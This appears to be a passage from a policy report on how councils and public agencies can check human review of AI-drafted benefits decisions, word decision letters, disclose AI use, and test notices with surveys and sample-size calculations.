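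Barysė and Sarel asked people how fair algorithms are at four stages of a court's work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. People generally thought algorithms were fairer at gathering information than at any other stage. But if a public body uses AI for the early stages and leaves the later ones to people, those people may be unable to catch an early mistake, as in the asylum example where the AI summary left out a police visit.

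### The same signature, four times as many errors

If a brief human review satisfies most people, a public body has little incentive to pay for a longer one. Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the danger that nominal oversight makes a flawed automated process seem legitimate.

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to draft 1,000 decisions, 100 of which are wrong. An officer reviews and signs every letter, correcting any error they notice and adding none. If officers catch 20% of the errors, 80 wrong decisions go out, compared with 20 if they catch 80%. An officer signs the letters in both cases, and if Chen's results carry over, most people will think the two processes are about equally fair.

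The third assumption is optimistic, so the last row of the table relaxes it.

| Type of review | Errors caught | Correct drafts spoiled | Wrong decisions sent | Drafts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Catches 20% of errors | 20 | 0 | 80 | 2% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 80 | 0 | 20 | 8% |
| Catches 80% of errors but spoils 2% of correct drafts | 80 | 18 | 38 | 9.8% |

If the weaker review takes one minute per draft and the stronger one takes 20, the stronger review requires an extra 317 hours of staff time. If it introduces no errors into correct drafts, it prevents 60 wrong decisions, which works out to a little over five extra hours for each. That time seems well spent when a mistake can make someone lose her home, but hard to justify for a library fine.

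The office should also compare these figures with its own error rate before AI. If officers working alone would have got 50 of the 1,000 decisions wrong, AI makes the service less accurate with the weaker review and more accurate with the stronger one. An office that has never measured its own error rate can't know whether AI has made its decisions more or less accurate.

Participants in Chen's experiments weren't deceived about the review, since they were told when it was brief, but they may have assumed that a brief look catches most mistakes. Researchers could test this by telling participants how many errors the reviewer catches. If people objected to a reviewer who misses four errors in five, that would show that their acceptance of brief review depends on the often mistaken belief that it catches most errors.

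### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

No public body appears to have published how often its officials overrule AI-drafted benefits decisions, or how often they were right to do so. The closest recent evidence is *LLMs in social services* (2026), in which Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult multiple-choice questions each about eligibility for food stamps.

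Of these caseworkers, 31 worked alone and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so they could measure how wrong suggestions affected the caseworkers' answers.

Caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the questions right. Those who saw suggestions from a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time got 76% right. But on the easiest questions, where people did best without help, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by two-thirds. Many caseworkers who could probably have answered correctly on their own accepted the chatbot's wrong answer.

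Caseworkers also rejected good advice. When every suggestion was correct, they still got only 65% of the hard questions right, compared with 22% without suggestions. Real reviewers will therefore probably spoil some correct drafts, as in the table's last row.

These results don't show what share of errors officials in a benefits office would catch. The caseworkers help people apply for many programmes and don't decide claims, so specialist officials might catch more. But officials with a queue of 60 drafts might catch fewer.

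Some officials are willing to disagree with a machine. *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found that child welfare workers were unlikely to change their decisions to match an algorithm's score. The workers justified this by saying that the algorithm relied too much on historical data and did not account for the context.

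However, a risk score is probably easier to ignore than a finished letter. An official who disregards a score can carry on with the decision she was already making, but one who disagrees with a draft letter has to write a new one, and so finishes later than colleagues who sign theirs.

The need for meaningful human oversight creates a problem for the business case for AI. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing in the Age of General-Purpose AI* (2026), which focuses on policing, argues that AI tools save as much time as they promise only if people relax their checking. It calls it incoherent to hope for both the full savings and meaningful oversight.

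How long a proper check takes depends on what the AI has done. If it has read a 200-page file and proposed a refusal, checking the proposal properly means going back to much of the file. But if the officer has already decided and recorded her findings, she can compare a one-page letter with them in a couple of minutes. Even a thorough check can be quicker than drafting, just as checking a long calculation is quicker than working out how to do it.

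An agency also should not assume that AI will free up staff time for review. In a randomised trial on old cases, Magesh and colleagues gave unemployment adjudicators in Colorado a tool that drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers. The adjudicators could edit, delete or add questions. They liked the tool, and its questions were much better than those in the old case records. But adjudicators who used it worked no faster and produced no better questions than those who didn't, although the tool may have made their work more consistent. If Colorado had relied only on staff satisfaction and the comparison with old records, it would have concluded that the tool was a success.

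### Finding out whether the review is real

Time per case is the easiest thing to measure. If an officer approves a refusal 40 seconds after opening a long file, she hasn't read it. Nevada officials' estimates of how long it takes to check a draft range from three minutes to 30, so an agency needs its own records. It should look at individual cases as well as the average, and at whether long files take longer than short ones. A long time doesn't prove that the officer read the file, because she may have left it open while doing something else.

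How often staff make changes is also informative, provided that the office counts changes to the result or the reasons separately from minor corrections such as punctuation. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, an article for company managers, suggests counting how often staff went against a recommendation over six months. If they never did, either the system was exceptionally accurate or staff are allowed to disagree but cannot do so in practice.

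*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high change rate doesn't prove good review either, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the statistics. The table of 1,000 drafts shows why the rate alone can't distinguish a negligent office from an excellent one. A change rate of 2% could mean that reviewers missed four-fifths of the errors in a poor batch, or that they caught every error in a batch where only 2% of drafts were wrong.

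Reviewers also need the authority to change or reject the draft. A manager can check this by tracing what happens when a reviewer disagrees with one. If approving a draft takes one click, but rejecting it requires a form and a supervisor's permission and causes the officer to miss a target, most officers will learn to approve drafts. Reviewers also need the original evidence, not just an AI summary of it.

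*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring reviewers to give a reason for agreeing with the machine as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of the agreements. In the rent case, the officer could write, "I read her note about her mother's money and checked who paid the £5,000 in." The officer should write this herself, since a language model could produce it for a draft that nobody had read.

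It also recommends that officials form their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. This is close to the arrangement that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated fairest, and it lets the office measure how often officials disagree with the AI and how often they then change their minds. It takes the most time, so an office may want to use it only for refusals or a random sample of cases.

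The most direct way to test whether officers catch mistakes is to plant some. The office takes closed cases with known answers, puts a mistake in the draft for each one, and mixes these drafts into officers' normal work. Officers should know that the office does this, but not which drafts it has altered. The office also has to block the altered drafts from going out.

The planted mistakes should resemble the ones the AI makes. A refusal addressed to the wrong person is easy to spot, so an officer who catches it may still miss that a draft leaves out the £5,000. Some drafts should cite the wrong rule, some use an outdated bank balance, and some omit a fact that appears only in the original form.

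Fifty planted errors are enough for a rough estimate. If officers catch 40 of them, the true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 67% and 89%, well above 20%. One good result isn't enough, though, because reviewers' habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back. Similarly, reviewers who are careful in the first month may be signing without checking by the sixth.

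If officers miss most of the planted errors, the office should give them fewer drafts and easier access to the evidence, then test them again. If they still miss most of the errors, the office should stop counting their signatures as human review and give claimants the safeguards the law requires for automated decisions.

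## Choosing the wording and saying that AI was used

Once an official has settled the decision and checked the reasons, the public body still has to choose how to word the notice and whether to say in it that AI was used. These choices can conflict, because AI editing tends to make official writing more pleasant to read, but people who learn that AI was involved often trust the sender less.

### What AI editing does to an official reply

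In *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens* (2026), Zhang and Nie tested AI editing on real correspondence. They took 20 exchanges from the Local Leaders Message Board, a Chinese website where residents write to local governments and officials answer. GPT-4o rewrote the officials' replies to make them clearer, more polite and more empathetic. Then 220 citizens each rated three original and three rewritten replies, without knowing that AI had edited any of them.

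The rewritten replies scored higher on all six 5-point scales. Politeness rose by 0.34 points, satisfaction with the content by about 0.3, trust in government and empathy by 0.27 each, and the feeling of being heard by 0.24. Judging from the paper's standard errors, the gain in trust was about a quarter of a standard deviation, nearly as large as the drop in perceived fairness in Bradford's police chat experiment. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that tone is worth some effort.

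Clarity improved least, by 0.10 points. For service requests it rose from 3.89 to 3.91, which the paper reports as highly significant. That significance is implausible for a 0.02-point rise with only about 260 ratings, so the estimates across all topics are a better guide.

Some of the gain may have come from new content, because the researchers told the model to reassure people, where appropriate, by outlining what the government was doing. A reply that mentions an inspection next week will please people more than one that doesn't, but someone then has to carry out the inspection. A council that edits letters this way should check each draft for promises that no official made.

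The participants were also unlike most benefits claimants. Nearly three quarters were 35 or younger, almost nine in ten had a degree, and all judged replies to other people's messages.

The results on urgency and empathy were weaker in the other half of the study, where AI rewrote the citizens' messages and 214 civil servants rated them. They rated the rewritten messages as more polite (by 0.52 points) and more respectful (by 0.39), but no more urgent. They also felt less need to respond with empathy, but the difference was only 0.11 points and may be due to chance. Zhang and Nie had predicted that softer language would hide signs of distress, and the results weakly support this but don't establish it.

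If a council offers claimants an AI tool for writing appeals, the tool could change "I will be on the street on Friday" to "I would appreciate a prompt response." The tool should keep dates and consequences in the claimant's own words.

### Plain words in a sober letter

People who rate a letter highly may still ignore it. *The Formality Effect* (Linos, Lasky-Fink and colleagues, 2023) measured what 65,172 people in the US did after receiving real government letters. Each of its three field experiments compared a formal black-and-white letter with an informal one that used features such as colour, pictures or a chattier tone.

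| What the letter asked people to do | Recipients | How the two versions differed | Extra response to the formal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register as a local, minority-owned or woman-owned business | 10,000 | Look, tone, length and reading level | 1.9 percentage points (25% more) |
| Join a scheme that covers ambulance rides | 35,172 | Mainly look; the informal version was also shorter | 0.8 percentage points (45% more) |
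| Visit a website about a tax credit | 20,000 | Look only | 0.8 percentage points (28% more) |

The researchers showed the letters to 351 academics and practitioners, most of whom did not expect this result. For each pair, more than 84% predicted that the informal version would do better.

Only the tax credit letters kept the wording identical, so only they isolate the effect of appearance. None of the letters in the wider project meaningfully increased the number of people who claimed the credit, even when they drew a better response.

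In follow-up surveys, people thought the sender of a formal letter was more competent and trustworthy, and the request more important. There was no sign that formality changed how well they understood the letter. Formality is also distinct from complexity, since a plain layout made a letter seem more formal even when its language was informal. A council can therefore write a formal letter in short, simple sentences without jargon.

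All three letters invited people to do something, and none was a refusal. After a refusal, the useful action is to send missing evidence or appeal before the deadline. If formality works by making a letter seem important, a formal refusal may prompt more appeals. A council may not welcome them, but a claimant who mistakes a refusal for a flyer and throws it away without noticing the deadline is much worse off.

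### Sympathy from the organisation that refused

Suppose the letter to the woman in the rent case begins, "We are truly sorry and understand how stressful this must be." She may take this as respect, but she may also notice that the sympathy comes from the council that has just refused to help with her rent.

Experiments on AI-written empathy mostly study personal advice and emotional support, where the writer has not harmed the reader. Their findings apply to refusals only by analogy, but they suggest which kinds of warmth are most likely to lose their effect when readers know that AI wrote the message.

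In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) had 641 people rate advice to a friend facing a break-up. People wrote half of the texts and GPT-4 wrote the other half. The researchers randomly labelled each participant's texts as human-written or AI-written, or left them unlabelled, regardless of who had written them. Participants rated the AI's advice as better and its author as more aware of the friend's feelings and keener to help. Even when labelled as AI-written, the AI's advice scored higher for quality (3.91 out of 5) than human advice labelled as human-written (3.64).

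The label made no clear difference in that experiment, but the researchers had excluded almost a third of the original participants for failing to recall their instructions. In a second experiment, with 500 people, the label appeared on every page. The AI label reduced quality ratings by 0.31 points and the impression that the author had been through similar feelings or situations by 0.33 points. Its effects on whether the author seemed to notice the friend's feelings or want to help did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance.

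This suggests that a letter should show awareness of the reader's situation without claiming to share her feelings. "Your rent is due on 1 June, and this decision leaves you to pay all of it" shows that someone has noticed her problem. If the next sentence explains how to apply for an emergency payment, it also shows a wish to help. Neither sentence depends on the writer having feelings, so both should lose less of their effect if she learns that AI drafted them.

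Other experiments found similarly mixed reactions. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that AI messages made people feel more heard than human messages did, but that people felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. When both kinds of message were accurately labelled, people felt equally heard, according to a summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

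In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose whether a human or an AI would respond to a distressing situation, and mostly chose the human. But when they chose the AI, they rated its response as better and thought more effort had gone into it. Claimants can't choose who writes their refusals, so these ratings may be too favourable to apply to them.

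The finding about effort seems to conflict with research on messages that people send with AI's help. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites work in which readers took the sender's use of AI as a sign of low effort and insincerity. Both findings can hold, because an AI that answers in its own name hasn't avoided any work, whereas a person who has AI write an apology may seem not to care. A council letter is more like the apology, because it is sent on behalf of officials who should have paid attention to the case. On the other hand, a benefits decision is among the most formal of messages, and the same paper cites research in which users of AI writing tools found them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for personal ones.

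In a refusal, then, courtesy and practical help seem safe, while strong expressions of feeling are risky. The risk grows with repetition, because a claimant who gets the same heartfelt paragraph in three letters will probably stop believing it, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### How disclosure affects trust

Disclosure means telling the recipient that the public body used AI, and for what. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports the broadest set of experiments on its effects. In all 13 experiments, people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who didn't. The experiments covered supervisors, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds.

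Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, a University of Arizona press release, reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that AI had helped with grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Gentler wording, such as a statement that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed it, didn't prevent the fall. It made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the use of AI.

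Disclosure can also change what people do. *AI helps until you say it does*, by Niu, Wang and colleagues, reports a fundraising experiment in which letters written by people and by AI increased donations by similar amounts. The increase disappeared when the letters disclosed that AI was involved, even if it had only edited a human's text.

These are imperfect analogies for a public body. A designer sells her own skill, so a client who learns that AI did the work may feel overcharged. A fundraising letter has to move people, so it fails if they doubt its sincerity. A benefits decision, however, takes effect even if the reader finds the wording insincere.

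In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues studied a real public body, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In December 2024 they showed 1,500 American adults four genuine CDC posts on health subjects such as hearing loss and antibiotics. As far as the researchers knew, the posts had not involved AI. Some participants saw a notice that AI had generated or edited the messages, others saw a denial, and others saw nothing about AI. A final group read all four messages and then read supposed news reports saying that the CDC had used AI and decided not to disclose it.

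Upfront disclosure lowered the messages' credibility by 0.18 points out of 7, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Saying "edited" instead of "generated" didn't help. When people found out later, they rated the CDC itself 0.50 points less trustworthy than after upfront disclosure, about a third of a standard deviation.

The paper is inconsistent about whether upfront disclosure also harmed trust in the CDC. Its results section reports that disclosure reduced trustworthiness by 0.18 points, but its discussion says upfront disclosure had no effect. Both can be true if the 0.18 is an average for everyone who learned about the AI, including those who learned late. If the groups were equal in size, upfront disclosure would have barely reduced trust in the CDC, while late discovery would have reduced it by about half a point.

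The abstract also says that people who saw a disclosure retained 17% less information, but the figure appears to describe a fall in the odds of a correct answer. Participants got 79% of the questions right on average, and 17% lower odds would reduce that to about 76%. A drop of three percentage points would still matter if what people forgot from a decision letter was the appeal deadline.

Even this study is only a partial match, because it tested health tips rather than decisions about individuals. Its late disclosure was also particularly harsh, since participants read that the CDC had deliberately kept quiet about using AI. People might be more forgiving of a council that never thought to mention it.

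### When the loss is small

Disclosure does not always reduce trust by much. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) had 1,455 members of a US health system's patient panel rate replies to patients' questions. Out of 5 points, satisfaction was 0.30 points higher for AI-drafted replies than for doctors' replies, and 0.13 points lower when a reply was attributed to AI instead of the doctor. An AI draft labelled as AI should therefore still score slightly higher than a doctor's reply labelled as the doctor's. The effect of the label didn't clearly differ between questions about a prescription refill and a possible cancer, although the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

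In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026), 547 people judged a message in favour of remote work. When the message was a work email, they trusted its sender about as much if AI had helped (5.38 out of 7) as if the sender had written it alone (5.53). Trust was far lower, at 4.11, if AI had written the whole email without oversight. For a social media post, even help from AI clearly reduced trust. If official letters resemble work emails, an officer who decides a claim and uses AI to refine her explanation may lose little trust by saying so.

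Messages may also stay persuasive when they are labeled as AI-generated. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans AI-generated messages about public policies. Telling readers that AI had written a message didn't make it less persuasive. According to an earlier version of the paper (2025), the label credited an "expert" AI model, which may have helped the messages stay persuasive.

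The effect of using AI also depends on what it replaces. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes experiments by Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch on legislators' replies to constituents, including replies that disclosed the use of AI. The Living Library reports that standard replies did poorly, while AI-assisted ones increased trust, particularly when a human was involved. Many benefits letters already consist of standard paragraphs, so a disclosed AI draft that addresses the claimant's own case could be an improvement.

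Researchers disagree about whether it helps to say that a person was involved. It didn't help in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, or in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, where people found advice from "human + AI" no more empathic or reliable than advice from AI alone. But Long and colleagues cite research by Altay and Gilardi on news headlines, in which readers assumed that an AI label meant full automation. The label's harm disappeared when the researchers explained that AI had played only a limited part. A phrase like "edited by AI" may be too short to correct that assumption, but a sentence about what the officer did might.

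### What silence costs the claimant

A council that cares only about its ratings has a reason not to mention that it used AI. Readers rarely suspect AI in competent writing, and Long and colleagues found that a message that did not mention AI was about as credible as one that explicitly denied using it.

This silence puts the claimant at a disadvantage. If she knew that AI had summarised her form, she could ask whether the summary mentioned her mother's £5,000. Otherwise she will probably assume that an officer read her explanation and rejected it, and she may use her appeal to argue about who owns the money when she should be pointing out that nobody saw her evidence. Asylum applicants whose interviews the Home Office summarises with AI are in the same position.

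Silence is also a risk for the council, because freedom of information requests, court cases or journalists are likely to reveal its use of AI. Even if upfront disclosure really lowered trust in the CDC by 0.18 points, being found out would lower it by 0.68. On those figures, a council can expect to keep more trust by staying silent only if the chance of exposure is below about one in four. This is a rough calculation from a study of health tips, but few councils could be confident that a system affecting thousands of letters would stay secret.

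A fall in trust after disclosure isn't necessarily a mistake that the council needs to correct. Some readers will trust an AI-drafted letter less because they know such letters can contain errors. They may then check it more carefully, which is useful if the letter does contain an error.

Where the law already requires disclosure, the council has no choice to make. For everything else it has three main options.

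**Always disclose.** Cavalier and colleagues argue that patients have a right to information relevant to their care, and that hiding it would worsen an existing imbalance of power. Both points apply at least as strongly to a council and someone who can't pay her rent. A universal rule is also easy to follow and doesn't let officials omit a use because it is embarrassing. Its main weakness is that it treats using AI to correct spelling the same as using it to recommend refusing a claim. If every letter includes the same disclosure, claimants will learn to skip it, including the few whose evidence an AI has misread.

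**The council could disclose AI use only when it affected the result.** This would draw attention to the cases where the information could help someone appeal, and avoid needlessly losing trust when AI only corrected punctuation. However, the council would have to know when AI had affected the result. If an AI summary leaves out the £5,000, the officer who relies on it won't know that the omission changed her decision, so she would sincerely report that AI made no difference. It would work better to base the rule on the task, and disclose AI use whenever AI selected, summarised or assessed evidence, recommended a result, or wrote reasons that an officer hadn't already recorded.

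Disclosing the use of AI only on request keeps letters short and lets people choose how much they want to know. Cavalier and colleagues consider letting each patient choose in advance whether to receive this information, which they find ethically reasonable but hard to put into practice. However, people can't ask about something they don't suspect, and those who did ask would tend to be confident claimants or people with advisers, who are already better at challenging decisions.

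A combination of the second and third options seems best. The notice would include a short statement whenever AI did one of the listed tasks and offer details to anyone who asks. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026), an experiment with 40 news readers, gives this some support. Detailed disclosures reduced trust but one-line disclosures did not, although a study of this size could have missed a small loss of trust from the single line. Even the one-line version made readers check sources more often, and a claimant should likewise check a refusal. About two thirds of the readers preferred the detailed version, so the details should be easy to get.

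### Sentences for the notice

"We use AI to improve our services" gives a claimant nothing to check. Cavalier and colleagues cite the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's argument that mere disclosure means little to patients, while technical detail may overwhelm them. A useful statement avoids both problems by explaining what the AI did, what a person did and whom to contact. These examples are for the rent case:

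| What happened | What the notice could say |
|---|---|
| AI turned the officer's notes into a letter | "Ms Reid read your form and bank statements and decided your claim. AI software helped her write this letter, and she checked it. If something is wrong, call her on this number." |
| AI summarised the evidence | "AI software summarised your form for Ms Reid, who used the summary to decide your claim. Call this number if you want to see the summary or correct it." |
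| AI recommended a refusal | "AI software recommended that we refuse your claim. Ms Reid then read your form and bank statements and made the decision. Call this number to ask what the software recommended and why she agreed." |
| Software decided alone | "Software compared your savings with the limit and refused your claim. No officer has looked at it yet. Call this number if you want an officer to decide it again." |
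| A chatbot delivers the decision | "You are chatting with AI software. It can explain the decision but can't change it. Type OFFICER to reach Ms Khan, who can." |

Each sentence has to be true of the particular case. If Ms Reid read only the summary, the letter can't say that she read the form. Writing the statement may therefore reveal a problem with the process. If a council is reluctant to print "No officer has looked at it yet", it should consider having an officer look at it before sending the letter.

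The most popular wording isn't always the most honest. In a survey by Cavalier and colleagues, 893 respondents ranked five disclosure statements, and a third of them gave first place to one saying that Dr. T. had written the message "with the support of automated tools." But in the study, AI had drafted the messages and doctors had changed them only minimally. The statement would give patients the false impression that the doctor had done most of the writing. The survey also measured only which statements people liked, not how each one affected their trust in a reply.

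No published experiment appears to have tested statements this specific in official decision notices. Henning and Langenbach's is probably the closest, but it tested only one way of disclosing that a decision was automated. Nobody seems to know, for example, whether naming Ms Reid offsets the effect of mentioning the software, or whether offering to show people the summary leads more of them to correct it. The second question matters more to the woman with her mother's £5,000, and a council could answer it by counting the corrections.

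## Testing a notice before and after it is used

A council can count corrections to see whether claimants act on the information in a notice. It has to ask claimants how fair they think the process was, and check the files to see whether the decisions were right. It can start before anyone receives the notice by paying claimants to read invented cases, and then repeat the main measurements on real notices.

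### What to ask

Many researchers measure perceived fairness with a single question. The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) lists several such studies, including Lee's comparison of scheduling and hiring. A single question is quick to answer, but if the score falls, a council can't tell whether people found the letter confusing, rude or just unwelcome.

Courts have tested better survey questions about fairness. The National Center for State Courts' *Access and Fairness* (2022), a survey for American court users, asks people who took part in a hearing six questions about fairness. The center's *Measuring Access and Fairness in Remote Court Proceedings* reports that courts in Ohio, Kansas and Vermont tried a draft on more than 4,300 people, and researchers then cut it to the questions that courts could act on.

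Most fairness scales only have questions about good treatment. If the lowest answer to "Did they treat you with respect?" is "to a very small extent", people could choose it for a bland letter or an insulting one. *Adding the “In” to Justice* (Colquitt, Long and colleagues, 2015) therefore added questions about bad treatment. In its study of employees, a scale with both kinds of question explained more of people's reactions than the usual scales did.

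The questions below come from these two surveys and from the police chat experiment by Bradford and colleagues, reworded for a benefits letter. People answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). For questions marked (R), agreement is a bad sign, so the council subtracts the answer from 8.

| Subject | Questions | Adapted from |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | "I had a chance to tell my side before the council decided." "My views went unheard." (R) | National Center for State Courts; Colquitt and colleagues |
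| Neutrality | "The council based its decision on the facts." "The process was one-sided." (R) | Bradford and colleagues; Colquitt and colleagues |
| Respect | "The council treated me with respect." "The council was rude to me." (R) | National Center for State Courts; Colquitt and colleagues |
| Clarity | "The council explained its decision clearly." "The council was secretive about how it decided." (R) | Bradford and colleagues; Colquitt and colleagues |
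| Outcome fairness | "I got the decision I deserved." "The decision was inappropriate, given my circumstances." (R) | Bradford and colleagues; Colquitt and colleagues |

A council that tests AI wording could also borrow Colquitt's question about whether messages seem "generic" or "canned".

A questionnaire for testing a notice shouldn't drop a subject just because a shorter scale gives consistent answers. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) used four process questions, on consistency, bias, accuracy and ethics, and people's answers to them agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.91 out of 1. But none of the four covers voice, so a system that gives people no chance to be heard could still score well.

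### Why process and outcome need separate scores

The first eight questions make up the process score, and the last two make up the outcome score. People's answers to the two sets are so closely correlated that combining the scores may seem reasonable, and Henning and Langenbach did combine them.

But the correlation shows only that people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly, not that a new letter will change both. If the letter lowered everyone's process rating by 0.4 points and left their outcome ratings alone, the correlation would stay the same. The average of the two scores would fall by only 0.2 points, and the council would need nearly four times as many people to detect that as to detect the 0.4-point fall in the process rating.

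The two scores also call for different remedies. A better letter or an earlier phone call might raise a low process score, while a low outcome score may mean that the decisions are wrong or that people object to the rule. *Justice at the millennium* (2001), a meta-analysis of 183 studies, found that different kinds of justice are moderately to highly related, but each helps explain how fair people think something is.

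*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) combines six questions into one score. The questions cover whether a hiring process is fair, whether its decisions will be fair and whether it will make mistakes. Their reliability is 0.91, but a fall in the average would not show which of these perceptions had changed.

The council should also score refusals and awards separately. Otherwise the letters would look better in a month when it happened to grant more claims.

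### Separating the wording from the disclosure

The effects of AI wording and of disclosing the use of AI can cancel out, so a council could wrongly conclude that AI made no difference. For example, letters written by officers and AI-drafted letters that disclose the use of AI might both get a process score of 4.5 because the new wording raised the score by 0.3 and the disclosure lowered it by 0.3. Something similar happened in the study of emotional support summarised in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

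*Know Your Author* (2026) points out that much research compares different human and AI texts, so readers may be reacting to the text, to the supposed author or to both. Its solution, for short fiction, is to keep the text the same and change only the label. A council needs to know about the wording too, so it should vary both. These scores are invented:

| | No mention of AI | Letter says that AI wrote it |
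|---|---|---|
| Officer's wording | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| AI wording | 4.8 | 4.5 |

All four letters report the same decision by the same officer, with the same facts and the same kind of reasons. If one letter gave a causal reason and another gave only the abstract rule, the test would measure the effect of the reasons instead of the effects of AI wording and disclosure. Here AI wording adds 0.3 points whether or not the letter mentions AI, and disclosure subtracts 0.3 points whoever wrote the letter. The council could reasonably keep the AI wording and try to improve the disclosure.

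The effect of disclosure might depend on the wording. Disclosure could lower scores by 0.1 points with the officer's wording and by 0.5 with the AI's, perhaps because readers who know about the AI start to notice stock phrases. In that case the council should work on the wording first.

The letter with an officer's wording and an AI label contains a false statement, so the council can show it only to volunteers who know that the cases are invented, and should explain the label to them afterwards. Every statement about AI in a real notice has to be true, so the council can compare only the other three versions in real cases. If it has to disclose AI drafting, it can compare only two.

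*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested apologies and accusations with and without an AI label, and found that readers learned less about the sender's moral character from labelled messages. A lower respect score after disclosure may therefore mean that claimants see the labelled letter as weak evidence of respect without finding it offensive. The paired questions can help to tell the two apart, because in the first case agreement with "The council treated me with respect" would fall while agreement with "The council was rude to me" stayed low.

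### How many people a test needs

The size of a test depends on the smallest difference that the council wants to detect. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that they would detect a real difference of that size in four tests out of five, and that if there were no difference, only one test in 20 would wrongly find one. For average scores, the number of people in each group is:

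n = 2 × 7.849 × SD² ÷ d²

SD is the standard deviation of the scores and d is the difference in points. The figure 7.849 is (1.96 + 0.84)² before rounding, where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With a standard deviation of 1.5 on a 7-point scale:

- To detect 0.4 points: 2 × 7.849 × 2.25 ÷ 0.16 ≈ 221 people per group
- To detect 0.2 points: 2 × 7.849 × 2.25 ÷ 0.04 ≈ 883 people per group

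Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. The loss to plan for with a chatbot is 0.15 to 0.3 standard deviations, or about 0.2 to 0.45 points on this scale, so 221 people per group could easily be too few. The standard deviation is also an assumption. If it were 1.8, roughly the value for a single letter in Henning and Langenbach's data, detecting a difference of 0.4 points would take 318 people per group.

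With 221 people for each of the four letters, the council could compare any two of them. It would need twice as many, 442 per letter, to find out whether disclosure lowers the score by 0.4 points more with AI wording than with an officer's, because that comparison combines the random error of four averages instead of two.

Compliance needs larger groups still, because each person either complies or doesn't. If p₁ and p₂ are the two compliance rates, the formula is:

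n = 7.849 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would take 7.849 × (0.24 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,531 people per group. The fall estimated from the Queensland breath tests was smaller, at two to four percentage points. Detecting a fall from 70% to 67% would take about 3,760 people per group, which is more than many councils could reach without working with other councils.

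These are the numbers of people whose results the council needs. If a quarter of recipients answer the survey, the council has to send 884 letters to get 221 answers. For repayments, it can check its own accounts and get a result for every recipient.

A council will often hope to find no difference between the groups, but a small test can easily miss a real one. With 221 people per group, the margin of error is about 0.28 points either way, so there could be a real fall of a quarter of a point even if the two averages are equal. The council should decide before the test how large a fall it would accept, for instance 0.2 points. With 883 people per group, the margin is 0.14 points, so if the observed fall is 0.05, the true fall is probably no more than 0.19, which is just within that limit.

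### Results that mislead

Most of the experiments on official decisions ask about a stranger's case, which is easier to be calm about than one's own. One improvement is to give participants a small result of their own. In the University of Kansas's *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows*, nearly 250 people applied for a role in an online exercise and answered questions after learning whether they had got it. A council could let volunteers apply for a £10 bonus and refuse some of them by letter. Being refused £10 is much less serious than losing help with rent, so the council also needs to ask real recipients.

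Dong and colleagues found that claimants were six points less accepting of AI than other people, so the average from a sample in which only a fifth of people were claimants would overstate claimants' acceptance by almost five points. Advisers can't stand in for claimants either. In the Nebraska Supreme Court's *Court User Survey Report* (2022), lawyers rated access to the courts significantly higher than members of the public did.

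Excluding people who fail an ordinary attention check after random assignment carries the same risk as the one-sided exclusions in the police chat experiment. People who find a letter dull or confusing are more likely to fail a question about it, so excluding them makes the letter seem better than it is. The main analysis should keep everyone in the group the council first assigned them to.

*Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) found that people who have a say come to expect the result they want. If a claimant rates the process the day after commenting on a draft finding, her rating may reflect the result she hopes for. The council should ask her when she gets the decision and again some months later, when she knows whether anyone answered the phone number in the letter.

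**Comparing new letters with last year's.** In the Colorado trial by Magesh and colleagues, reviewers compared old questionnaires with new ones that staff had written without AI. The reviewers didn't know where the questionnaires came from, and they preferred the new one in 56% of comparisons and the old one in 26%. The staff in the trial may have been more skilled, had more time or taken more care because someone was studying them. To rule out such differences, a council should send the old and new letters during the same weeks and choose at random who gets which.

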